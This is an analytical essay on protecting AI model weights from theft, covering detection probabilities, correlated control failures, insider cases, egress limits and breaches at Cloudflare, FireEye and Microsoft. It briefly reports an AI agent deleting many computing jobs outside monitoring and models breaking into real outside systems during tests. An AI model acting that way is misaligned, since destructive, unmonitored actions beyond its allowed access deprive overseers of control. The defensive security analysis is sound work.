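Suppose an intrusion has *k* stages and the defender has the same chance *d* of detecting it at each. If the stages are independent, which they often aren't, the intruder's chance of getting through all of them undetected is (1 − *d*)^*k*. With seven stages and a 20 per cent chance of detection at each, that is 0.8^7, or 21 per cent. At 40 per cent it is 0.6^7, or just under 3 per cent.

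With seven stages, a defender who misses the intruder 60 per cent of the time at each stage still catches more than 97 per cent of attempts. But the defender's dilemma also allows for repeated attempts. If an attacker makes *n* independent attempts, and an attempt succeeds when it goes undetected at every stage, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*)^*n*. The table gives the results for seven stages.

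| Detection per stage | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 86% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 21% | 51% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 3% | 8% | 25% | 94% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% | 15% |

The two arguments are compatible because one concerns the number of attempts and the other the number of stages within an attempt. Neither specifies a detection rate. At 20 per cent detection per stage, an attacker needs about three attempts for an even chance of success. At 40 per cent they need about 25, and at 60 per cent more than 400. If detection improves modestly at every stage, a theft that a state could manage in a year could take it decades.

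Extra stages also help the defender. With 14 stages instead of seven, and still a 20 per cent chance of detection at each, only about 4 per cent of attempts pass unseen. This is why Securosis advises putting more monitored barriers inside the network, though a barrier that nobody monitors adds nothing to *k*.

Some of the simplifications favour the attacker, such as the assumption that every step works unless someone notices it. Real intruders also fail because a password is wrong or a door is locked. Other simplifications favour the defender, above all the assumption that detection always comes in time to stop the theft. The 100-attempt column is plausible, since RAND thought the top cyber powers could each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. But those operations have to cover all of a government's targets, and no outsider knows how many it would direct at one AI company.

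### What a failed attempt costs

The calculation also assumes that neither side learns anything from earlier attempts. Hutchins and colleagues thought this was badly wrong. They argued that attackers have to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep intrusions affordable, and that anything they reuse helps a defender who has seen it before.

Their evidence is three attempts on Lockheed in March 2009. On 3 March the company's team spotted a malicious email sent to five employees. A second attempt the next day targeted different people but had enough in common with the first for the team to recognise and block it. The third, on 23 March, had a new sender, new recipients and a new subject, and relied on a zero-day in Microsoft's software. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and did not issue a fix until 12 May. Lockheed still stopped the attempt, because the attackers had reused software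 from both earlier attempts and a network address from the second.

Suppose the chance of detection starts at 20 per cent per stage, and the defender learns enough from the first failed attempt to raise it to 40 per cent from then on. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 39 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if detection stays at 20 per cent.

How much an attacker loses depends on what the defender has learned to recognise. Bianco's "pyramid of pain" ranks the signs of an intrusion by how hard they are for the attacker to change. A network address is easy to replace, a tool takes more work, and habits and methods are the hardest to change. Bianco says in a later article that once defenders identify a tool or method, they can share it and block it everywhere, so a state that fails against an AI company may also lose access to targets it cares about more.

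There are reasons to discount this. Lockheed's team could write only about the attempts they had noticed, so if another group was using entirely new tools that month, it would not appear in the paper. Attackers also reuse tools to save money and effort, which an OC5 operation has much less need to do. And attackers learn from failure. In another of the paper's examples, attackers whom the defences had stopped in December returned in March with the same zero-day and got through by changing how they packaged and delivered it. By June the defenders had caught up at nearly every stage. The paper's argument depends on defenders adapting faster than attackers, which is not guaranteed.

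### Deception on both sides

Intruders depend on deception, since they have to pass for employees or for ordinary traffic. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015) that people had mistaken the ease of deception online for a general ease of attack. Deception also constrains attackers, who must hold back to stay hidden inside a complicated organisation, because exposure may ruin the operation or bring retaliation. Defenders can deceive too, by concealing what they have and laying traps. A Lawfare review of Lindsay's later book on secret statecraft quotes him making the same point, that defenders "can enjoy the same advantage in counterintelligence".

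The most common trap is a honeypot, a decoy system that no employee has any reason to use. Hutchins and colleagues listed it among the defences for the last stage of the kill chain, and Bianco counted "defenders have to play fair" as one of his five lies. Decoys are particularly useful against an intruder with a real employee's account. Opening an ordinary file is normal, but opening a decoy file is suspicious whoever does it, so decoys should cause few false alarms.

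One stage that is very hard to pass undetected can make up for mediocre monitoring at the others. Suppose a company keeps nine decoys that look exactly like its real store of weights, and opening any decoy always raises an alarm. An intruder who can't tell them apart has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the real one first, so the chance of detection at that stage is 90 per cent. If the chance of detection stays at 20 per cent at each of the other six stages, about 2.6 per cent of attempts go undetected. Doubling detection to 40 per cent at all seven stages instead would let slightly more through, about 2.8 per cent.

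In practice the decoys would be less convincing. Hundreds of machines may read the real weights all day to serve customers, and an intruder who can see that traffic will know which store is in use. An insider may know this without seeing the traffic. Gartzke and Lindsay's point about restraint also applies less to a thief who needs to stay hidden only until the copy is complete, although a state that fears retaliation still has a reason to be careful.

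### Cloudflare, November 2023

Companies rarely publish enough about an intrusion to test these claims. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, is an exception. In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas (2024) gave an almost hour-by-hour account of an intruder they believed was working for a state and seeking lasting, widespread access to the company's global network.

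The intruder began probing on 14 November 2023 and got into the internal wiki and the bug database the next day. They returned on 22 November, set up more lasting access and reached the system that holds the company's source code. The first alert came at 16:00 on 23 November, Thanksgiving Day in the United States, two minutes after the intruder had given administrator rights to an account. Analysts started investigating at 16:12 and had disabled that account by 16:35. The intruder's last known activity was at 10:44 the next morning.

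The dwell time was therefore about nine days, during which the intruder opened 202 of some 194,000 wiki pages and 36 of about two million bug reports. They viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories and gathered copies of 76 on a server they controlled. Cloudflare could not tell whether those copies had left the company and assumed that they had. Prince and colleagues found no sign that the intruder had reached the global network, the data centres, encryption keys, customer databases or AI models. The intruder also tried and failed to get into a new data centre in São Paulo that was not yet in use.

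The case supports the intruder's dilemma because the intruder got a foothold but missed the main goal, and one automated alert set off the response. But detection worked less well than this suggests. Two systems had refused the intruder entry on the first day, and these refusals were logged without alerting anyone. For nine days, it was mainly access controls and separation between systems that held the intruder back. Detection then helped end the intrusion, though the intruder's last known action came nearly 19 hours after the alert.

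The timing also fits a result from game theory. *FEB Research Report KBI_1812*, a working paper from the Belgian university KU Leuven, models an attacker who carries out a secret project of many activities while a defender tries to expose it. The attacker's best plan is to start each activity as late as possible, which leaves the defender less time to discover the project. Cloudflare's intruder spent the early days mostly reading, and took the most conspicuous steps in about two days just before and during a holiday. It is impossible to know whether the intruder planned it that way.

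Cloudflare generally knew its own network well, but it was wrong about four important credentials. After an earlier breach at a supplier, the company meant to replace thousands of exposed credentials. It missed these four, which staff mistakenly believed were unused, and the intruder got in with them. But the intruder needed days of reading to learn how the network was organised, and ran out of time before using that knowledge to gain further access.

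Responding to the intrusion was a heavy burden for the defender too. Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and restarted every machine in its global network. It also sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers, who found nothing wrong, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway. Much of the technical staff worked on little else until 5 January. An attacker who could provoke that reaction several times a year would do real damage without stealing anything.

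The account comes from the victim, Cloudflare, which had a strong incentive to present its defences well. The security company CrowdStrike investigated separately and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed, but Cloudflare had hired it. Cloudflare itself, with help from industry and government, judged that the attacker was a state.

For an AI company, the most important detail is probably the 76 repositories. If the intruder had wanted only those, the alert would have come too late to stop the theft. The AI models were safe because they were elsewhere, behind barriers the intruder had not passed. Cloudflare reported a later breach in which an attacker copied the text of its customer support cases from Salesforce, an outside service, in a campaign that hit hundreds of companies. This data was easier to reach because the attacker never had to cross Cloudflare's internal network, and the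 attacker got it out before Cloudflare noticed.

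## When controls fail together

The low percentages in the intruder's dilemma come from multiplying the chances of escaping detection at each stage, which is correct only if the stages fail independently. Suppose the museum's cameras, door alarms and motion sensors all run off one fuse. However good each one is, a thief who reaches the fuse box can disable them all. A single weakness that disables several controls at once is called a common-cause failure.

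Dependence between controls sometimes helps the defender. An attacker with several possible entry points is less likely to find a way in if they all rely on one login system than if each has its own. But an attacker who has to get past several barriers in a row is more likely to succeed if the barriers tend to fail together.

### One blind attempt in ten

With seven stages and a 40 per cent chance of detection at each, just under 3 per cent of attempts get through. But suppose that in one attempt in ten, a shared weakness disables detection at every stage, perhaps because the intruder controls the account that manages all the alarms. All of those attempts get through, along with just under 3 per cent of the rest, for a total of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.028, or about 12.5 per cent.

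The table gives the share of attempts that get through for other values.

| Detection per stage | No shared weakness | 1 attempt in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 22% | 25% | 29% |
| 40% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 5.2% | 10.1% |

A shared weakness matters little to a company with poor monitoring, which misses many intruders anyway, but a great deal to one with good monitoring. If the weakness affects one attempt in ten, raising detection from 40 to 60 per cent at every stage lowers an intruder's overall chance of going undetected only from 12.5 to 10.1 per cent. Halving the frequency of the weakness instead lowers it to 7.7 per cent. As long as the weakness affects one attempt in ten, adding stages cannot bring the chance below 10 per cent if the weakness prevents detection at those stages too.

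Over several attempts, the attacker's chance of success also depends on whether the shared weakness comes and goes or is permanent. If each of ten attempts has its own one-in-ten chance of meeting a blind system, the attacker has about a 74 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 25 per cent when there is no shared weakness. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance that the company has a permanent flaw, which every attempt would exploit, the chance of at least one success is about 32 per cent. It is lower than 74 per cent because nine companies in ten in this example don't have the flaw.

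### Why independence is rare

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies research on software reliability to security. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, a system that fails only when both do will fail once in a million uses. The paper calls such claims "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments with separately developed programs, failures were strongly correlated, so the combined systems were much less reliable than independence would suggest, though still much more reliable, on average, than single programs.

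Two controls by the same designer may have the same blind spot, and two products from one supplier may contain the same faulty component. If both controls rely on one login system, a single stolen account may defeat them both. But Littlewood and Strigini also showed that two controls can fail together even when they share no designer, supplier or login system, because some attacks are hard for anyone to detect.

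Their equation for two intrusion detectors, A and B, shows why. Let θ_A(*x*) be the chance that A misses a particular attack *x*, and let *Q*_A be the average of that chance over all the attacks the system may face. Define θ_B and *Q*_B in the same way. Even if the detectors are independent for each particular attack, the chance that both miss the next one is

*Q*_A × *Q*_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks, and negative when each tends to catch the attacks the other misses.

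Suppose half of all intrusions are noisy and half are quiet, and each detector misses 60 per cent of intrusions on average. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate that 36 per cent of intrusions will get past both detectors. The table compares two pairs of detectors. In the first pair, both detectors miss 30 per cent of noisy intrusions and 90 per cent of quiet ones. In the second pair, one detector has those same rates, while the other misses 90 per cent of noisy intrusions and 30 per cent of quiet ones.

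| Pair | Both miss a noisy intrusion | Both miss a quiet one | Both miss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths | 9% | 81% | 45% |
| Opposite strengths | 27% | 27% | 27% |

The effect grows with the number of stages. If all seven stages have the same strengths, nearly half of quiet intrusions get through and almost no noisy ones do. Overall, about 24 per cent of intrusions get through, although average detection is still 40 per cent per stage and multiplying the average miss rates gives 2.8 per cent. A capable attacker would choose to be quiet every time, which raises the share that gets through to 48 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini made a related complaint about published tests of detection products, which often gave only an average over a mixture of attacks, even though attackers control the mixture.

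They distinguished three approaches to making controls differ:

- Separation keeps controls away from common causes of failure, for example by running two detectors on different machines. The best a designer can hope for is independence, and some correlation usually remains.
- Forced diversity requires the controls to use different components or methods. In theory this can do better than independence, but nobody can say in advance by how much.
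- Tailored diversity chooses each layer to be especially strong against the attacks most likely to pass the others. The designer has to know a good deal about how each layer fails.

The two detectors that perform best individually may therefore not make the best pair. An AI company with an excellent monitor for unusual network traffic might gain more from adding a mediocre file-access monitor than from adding a second excellent traffic monitor.

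Littlewood and Strigini offered a model but no measurements of real intrusions. They thought it was nearly impossible to predict one-off attacks by hostile governments from past data, so the one-in-ten figure above is not an estimate. They still defended using probabilities, because some comparisons hold across a wide range of values. One example is the conclusion that a well-monitored company should worry most about shared weaknesses.

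### Identity systems and administrators

Nearly every barrier inside a company depends on a system that checks who someone is and what they may do. An intruder who takes over that system, or an administrator's account on it, can pass as an authorised employee at one barrier after another. Administrators can often change the monitoring as well. Making everyone log in through one closely watched service, as Zeltser's comparison with Agincourt suggests, reduces the number of ways in but makes a takeover of that service more damaging. It is probably still worthwhile for most companies, provided that other people watch the service using a separate system.

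A badly designed setting can do similar damage without an intruder. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August. On the platforms where outside workers judged its models' answers, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters that block help with biological weapons. It also switched off logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and roughly 50,000 people had access during that time.

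Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It also concluded that other similar problems it didn't know about had become more likely. The filters were meant to prevent misuse of the model, not the theft of weights. But the failure shows that a company can lose a barrier and the record that would reveal the loss at the same time, and not notice for eleven months.

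### Suppliers and contractors

A supplier's weakness can affect several of a customer's defences, or several customers, at once. A supplier can also repeat the same mistake across its work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that four incidents in which the company's models got into real outside systems all happened in tests built by one partner.

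Contractors raise a different problem because they have legitimate access, but the company may not have hired or vetted them. Outside vendors had vetted the 50,000 people on Anthropic's platforms, and The Next Web quotes Anthropic admitting that many of those vendors lacked adequate screening.

In April 2026, weaknesses at two suppliers helped an unauthorized group get access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had shared only with selected partners. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) relays reports that the group's members belonged to a private online community interested in unreleased models, and that they got in on the day the partners received the model. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg,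 one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information leaked from another supplier, the training company Mercor.

The group could send the model requests and read its answers, but they didn't get its weights. The model kept running on computers they didn't control, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

The Next Web gives more detail about what is probably the same incident, since the month, the model and the route through vendors match. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had used models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached the core networks.

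The response was fast, but detection took weeks and came from outside the company. That delay would have done much more harm if the contractors had been able to copy the weights. Anthropic had kept the ability to use the model separate from the ability to copy it, so a failure at a vendor did not expose the weights.

### Insiders and the Ding case

An insider who can already open the files may have only two of the seven stages left to get through. If each stage has a 40 per cent chance of detecting an attacker, that insider gets through undetected 36 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for an outsider who must pass all seven. Legitimate access is itself a shared cause of failure, because it defeats the locks, the login checks and much of the monitoring at once.

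The best documented insider theft at an AI company is Linwei Ding's theft from Google. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, and he worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists Google's controls, including guards, cameras, badges, two-factor login and a system that monitored certain data transfers. Google also limited the most sensitive documents to employees who needed them for their work. Ding was one of those employees, so most of these controls were no obstacle to him.

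According to the indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and by the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, but he did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

Google's monitoring eventually produced an alert in early December 2023, when security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 more files. An investigator interviewed him by video on 8 December. According to The Wire China's report on the trial, Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. Google still did not know about the earlier uploads when the investigator closed the case.

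Around 29 December, Google learned from an outsider that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Google suspended his access, searched its records and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The theft had gone undiscovered for about 19 months, including nearly eight months after the main series of uploads ended.

Google already had the records, but a Google witness testified that the form in which Ding copied the documents made them harder for its software to flag. The volume of data was also enormous. The Wire China reports that one system logged about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and another tracked six million uploads and downloads. On a smaller scale, Cloudflare's systems logged the intruder's first failed attempts without alerting anyone.

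An alert for mismatched locations should also have helped. According to the Department of Justice, Google's systems would generate one if an employee's badge and network connection were in different places. On three days in December, Ding's badge registered at his office in the United States while he was in China, but The Wire China says Google failed to flag the discrepancy. An intern who had helped him appear present told the court that she had not known he was raising money for a start-up.

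In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, but let the trade-secret convictions stand. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

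Ding took documents about chips and data centres, not model weights, and prosecutors produced no evidence that he passed them to anyone. Terabytes of weights would also have been much harder to move unnoticed than some 14,000 pages. The case is still discouraging because the theft was not the work of a professional. In a ruling quoted by Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding even gave a public presentation about the results, which a trained agent with the same access would presumably not have done.

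### Reducing shared causes

Defenders can reply that shared causes are themselves open to attack. Four measures address them fairly directly, though each leaves something open.

Under two-person approval, nobody can copy the weights or change who has access to them until a second person agrees. If 50 people each have a 0.1 per cent chance of betraying the company in a given year, there is about a 5 per cent chance that at least one of them will. Two-person approval lowers the risk to about 0.12 per cent, the chance that at least two are disloyal and so could approve each other's requests. With 1,000 people, it lowers the risk only from 63 per cent to 26 per cent, so it works best when few people have access.

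Those figures hold only if people betray the company independently, and a foreign intelligence service would try to coordinate them. If a service that had recruited one of the 50 employees had a 10 per cent chance of recruiting a second, the risk would be about 0.5 per cent, four times higher. The second person may also approve requests without reading them, or help a colleague without asking why, as Ding's intern did. An intruder who controls the login system may be able to impersonate both people.

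A company can require more than two approvals. Littlewood and Strigini describe voting schemes in which the designer chooses how large a majority to require. A larger majority makes it less likely that dishonest voters can carry a decision, but more likely that honest voters can't reach one. They also mention secret sharing, which splits a secret among several holders. A company could divide a key among five people so that any three can rebuild it, while any two learn nothing about it from their parts. The company could then lose two parts and still rebuild the key, but so could anyone who obtained three.

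Separation of duties gives different people different powers. For instance, the person who grants access to the weights can't read them, and neither that person nor anyone who can read the weights can alter the logs. If Anthropic had put its filters and logging under separate settings with separate owners, one mistake would probably not have disabled both. But whoever runs the underlying computers may be able to override every role at once. Companies also tend to grant broad powers in an emergency and forget to withdraw them.

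A company can protect stored weights by encrypting them and keeping the key inside a hardware device that can use it but will not release it. An intruder who uses a stolen administrator's password to copy the encrypted file still cannot run the model from that copy. But the weights have to be decrypted before the model can answer anyone, so they are exposed on the machines that serve it unless other protections cover them there. The device will also decrypt the file for an intruder who can pass as an authorised user. If every data centre uses the same type of device, a flaw in it is a new common cause of failure.

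Buying barriers from different suppliers makes it less likely that one flaw or one dishonest employee will defeat several of them. This approach, called forced diversity, costs money and produces more false alarms. It can also backfire. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a set of servers in which an intruder who gets into any one can corrupt the whole set, so adding servers makes the system weaker. A company that stores its weights with three different cloud providers has the same problem, because a thief needs to steal only the worst protected copy. If the company instead puts three suppliers' barriers in front of a single copy, the thief has to beat all of them.

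Alarms from outside a company are the least likely to fail for the same reason as its own controls. Tips exposed both Ding and the contractors using Mythos Preview, after internal monitoring had missed the contractors and seen only a small part of what Ding did. Two cases can't show how often this happens, particularly as the public rarely hears about thefts that internal alarms stop early. A company can make it easy for outsiders to report what they see, though it can't ensure that a tip arrives before the files are gone. It can also search further back when it gets an alert, which Google's investigator evidently did not do in early December.

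## Detection before the copy is complete

An alarm prevents the theft of model weights only if someone acts on it before the copy is complete. The calculations for the intruder's dilemma assume that every detection comes early enough to stop the theft. To check that assumption, a defender has to know how long the copying takes, how soon anyone would notice it, and how long it would then take to stop.

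### Protection, detection and reaction

Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, built a theory of computer security on these times. He recalled in Times Higher Education that he and a colleague had worked it out on bar napkins in Warsaw, while they waited five hours for their hosts. The rule is that a system is secure if

*P* > *D* + *R*

where *P* is how long the protection holds out against an attack, *D* is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and *R* is how long the defender then takes to stop it.

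In a later article, Schwartau used the example of a jewellery shop. A hammer goes through the window at once, so *P* is zero. Sensors detect the break within a second, and the robbers expect the police about two minutes later. The robbers have 121 seconds, and the owner's loss depends on how much they can grab in that time. With the same detection and response times, glass that took three minutes to break would keep the jewellery safe.

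Engineers can measure how long a given torch takes to cut through a bank vault's wall. Schwartau thought nobody could measure a computer network's strength this way, so to be cautious he set *P* to zero and advised companies to shorten *D* and *R*. With *P* at zero, *D* + *R* is the "exposure", the time an intruder has to do damage.

The same idea is familiar in physical security. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an American military handbook, recommends that once a sensor detects an intruder, a building's barriers should delay him for as long as the guards need to respond. If a museum's outer door takes an hour to cut through but has no alarm, and its gallery door has an alarm but takes only two minutes, the guards have two minutes to respond. The hour at the outer door doesn't help them. For a file, the equivalent of those two minutes is the time left in the transfer when the alarm goes off.

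### What a late alarm can still save

If a ministry discovers that a spy has been reading its email for a month, it has lost that month's messages but can protect all the later ones. Discovering a saboteur who is still preparing to shut down a power station may prevent all of the damage.

Nearly all the harm from stealing model weights comes when the copy is complete. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole. If they are right, a defender can still prevent most of the harm by cutting the connection when 90 per cent of the file has been sent. Once the transfer has ended, it is too late to prevent that harm, although removing the intruder may protect the next model.

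A theft may also trigger no alarm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk assessment, describes an incident in which an AI agent, a model working through a task by itself, deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover that agent, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. If the agent had copied something instead, nothing would have been missing, and staff might never have known.

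### How long a terabyte takes

The defender can calculate the protection time fairly easily from the size of the weights and the egress limit, which is a cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so it takes 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours, to transfer at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second. At ten megabits (10 million bits) per second, it takes about nine days. The table gives the times for other limits and for a four-terabyte file.

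| Egress limit | 1 terabyte | 4 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 9 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3.7 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 37 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | About a year |

These limits are only examples. In 2025, Anthropic announced egress limits as one of several new measures to protect weights against non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes them as making the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable", but gives no figures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still includes them among the ten controls in its assessment, but withholds caveats about six of the ten.

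An egress limit has an advantage over most other barriers because the delay it causes depends little on the attacker's skill. AI may help intruders reach the weights much sooner, but as long as the limit holds, the defender controls how fast they can copy the file out.

A slow transfer also gives the defender more chances to notice it. If a company had a 20 per cent chance of noticing each day, a one-day transfer would go unnoticed 80 per cent of the time and a nine-day transfer about 13 per cent of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because a monitor that misses a transfer one day may well miss it the next for the same reason.

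The main drawback of limiting bandwidth is inconvenience, because the company has to move its own weights between data centres and send answers to its customers. Ten megabits per second is enough to send about 400 pages of text every second, but a popular service sends far more than that in total, and images and video are much larger. The tightest limits are therefore probably practical only for systems that store weights and don't serve customers.

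Brown and colleagues also found that weights can be compressed much further for transfer than for use, which weakens the protection their size gives. A company that relies on an egress limit should therefore leave a wide margin when it calculates its protection time.

Brown and colleagues consider three defences: making the weights harder to compress, making them harder for an intruder to find, and adding forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks that help trace a stolen copy. They favour watermarks as effective and cheap. However, a watermark doesn't lengthen *P*, because it is useful only after the theft. It might still deter a state that fears exposure, or settle whether a suspicious foreign model is stolen.

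### Someone has to answer

Schwartau called reaction "a completely overlooked component of security". He divided it into telling the right person, getting that person to where they can act, and fixing the problem. In his example, these steps take two, five and two minutes, but he noted that the first can take as long as 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

Suppose a thief starts copying a terabyte at 5 p.m. on Friday and an alarm goes off at once, but nobody looks at it until Monday morning. If the transfer is limited to 100 megabits per second, the copy is complete by about 3:15 p.m. on Saturday. At ten megabits per second, only 29 per cent of the file has gone by the time staff see the alarm, and they have more than six days to stop the rest.

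A company can therefore set a higher bandwidth limit if it has staff on duty to respond sooner. If it needs a day to detect a transfer and then up to 64 hours to respond, it has to keep the limit below about 25 megabits per second to protect a one-terabyte file. If someone can always respond within an hour, the limit can be about 90 megabits per second. The analyst firm Gartner once complained that intrusion detection systems need people to watch them around the clock. In *The Speed of Security*, Schneier agreed but argued that companies should find cheap and effective ways to monitor the systems instead of giving up on them.

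The person on duty also needs permission to act. Schwartau had seen companies come almost to a standstill during an attack because they had no policy for responding to one. He recommended agreeing in advance what an administrator should do about each kind of alarm, so that they can act first and call management afterwards. In an AI company, the right response may be to disconnect a system that paying customers are using. If an analyst has to wake an executive for permission, the wait adds to *R*. An analyst who has already caused an outage over a false alarm may also hesitate to cause another.

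### FireEye and SolarWinds, 2020

FireEye, an American security company, discovered one of the largest known spying campaigns because its staff followed up on an alert. In late November 2020, someone registered a second phone on an employee's account to receive login codes. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that this happens often when a popular new phone comes out. The staff checked anyway and learned that the employee had not registered the second phone.

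More than 100 FireEye employees then worked almost around the clock on the investigation. They eventually traced the intrusion to Orion, SolarWinds' program for managing networks. Attackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published the details the next day so that other organisations could check their systems.

The delay before the alert was much longer than the response. Testimony in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2022) puts the attackers' trial run in October 2019 and the first harmful updates in March 2020. The software infected Mandiant, FireEye's investigations business, on 28 July, according to *The DOJ discovered the SolarWinds breach months before it was made public* (2023). That was about four months before the alert. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*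 reports Mandia's estimate of "several months", though he added that the intruders had not been active every day.

The attackers had already stolen from FireEye by the time of the alert. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that they took about 300 of the tools the company used to test its clients' defences. The wider campaign compromised nine federal agencies and 100 companies, according to The Washington Times (2021). Mandia told the Senate committee that the attackers went after emails and documents, and in some cases source code.

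The attackers had already stolen files, but the discovery still prevented a good deal of harm, including sabotage. About 17,000 organisations had downloaded the infected software, and the attackers had gone further into only a small fraction of them. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, said they could have carried out far more destructive operations if they had wanted to. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy used a feature of the malicious code to disable it. This made the code much harder to exploit, though it did not remove the attackers from networks they had already entered.

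FireEye could also make its stolen tools less useful. It released more than 500 countermeasures to help organisations detect or block them, and Mandia said in February 2021 that he had seen no evidence of anyone using the stolen tools. An AI company could publish nothing that would make stolen weights less useful.

With an egress limit of ten megabits per second, an intruder could copy a terabyte of weights in about nine days. If detection took the same four months, the limit would have to be below about 0.8 megabits per second to keep the copy from finishing first. This comparison somewhat overstates the defender's difficulty, because the four months run from the first infection and an intruder would need some of that time to reach the weights. A transfer of a terabyte should also be easier to notice than the theft of a few hundred tools. But FireEye was a security company, and a company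 whose monitoring is no better than FireEye's was can't count on detecting the copying within nine days.

Others had noticed signs of the campaign earlier. WIRED reported that in late May 2020 the US Department of Justice saw unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion. The department asked Mandiant and Microsoft for help, but no one recognized the significance of the traffic at the time. More than six months passed before the campaign became public. Because the early detection led to no effective response, *R* was very large.

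The security company Palo Alto Networks did much better. It says its software blocked an attempt to run malicious code on its Orion server on 5 October 2020, and that staff immediately isolated the server, found that no data had been lost and told SolarWinds. If the company's own account is accurate, the defence passed Schwartau's test. But the company thought the incident was isolated, and its detection did little for the other victims of the wider campaign, which stayed hidden for another ten weeks.

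### Storm-0558, 2023

The US State Department discovered the second campaign through an alert its own staff had written. The attackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to China, were reading email accounts that Microsoft hosted. They had a stolen copy of a signing key, a secret code Microsoft used to confirm the identity of people logging in. The key and a flaw in Microsoft's systems together let them into almost any account on the service. The fullest account of the intrusion is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, an American panel of officials and private experts.

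The US State Department's security team noticed unusual access to the department's mail on 15 June 2023. The next day, an alert the team called "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

The first known access to a mailbox was on 15 May, a month earlier. Access may have begun before then, but the standard logs went back only 30 days. The attackers could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They also reached accounts at 21 other organisations. The campaign's victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

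An egress limit would hardly have helped. At 100 kilobytes each, 60,000 emails come to six gigabytes, which would take only 80 minutes to copy at ten megabits per second. A terabyte of weights would take more than 150 times as long at the same rate, so a company alerted early has a better chance of stopping the theft before the copy is complete.

Even after State had confirmed the intrusion, the attackers got into six more of its accounts between 21 and 24 June. Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June, eight days after State's call. It had first assumed a more ordinary cause, such as stolen passwords or compromised devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its own investigation collecting victims' devices, partly because of Microsoft's early advice. An AI company should be able to react faster to a large transfer. It can disconnect the systems that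 hold the weights before it understands how the intruder got in, and that is an easier decision than cutting off a government's email.

Detection also depended on a premium service that few other victims had bought. It gave State a detailed log of access to its mailboxes, and State's staff had spent years learning to use the log. The attackers first got into the Commerce Department's email on 6 June. Commerce didn't have the log and found out only when Microsoft told it on 23 June. Microsoft, which ran the system, had not detected the intrusion itself. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies give every customer such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

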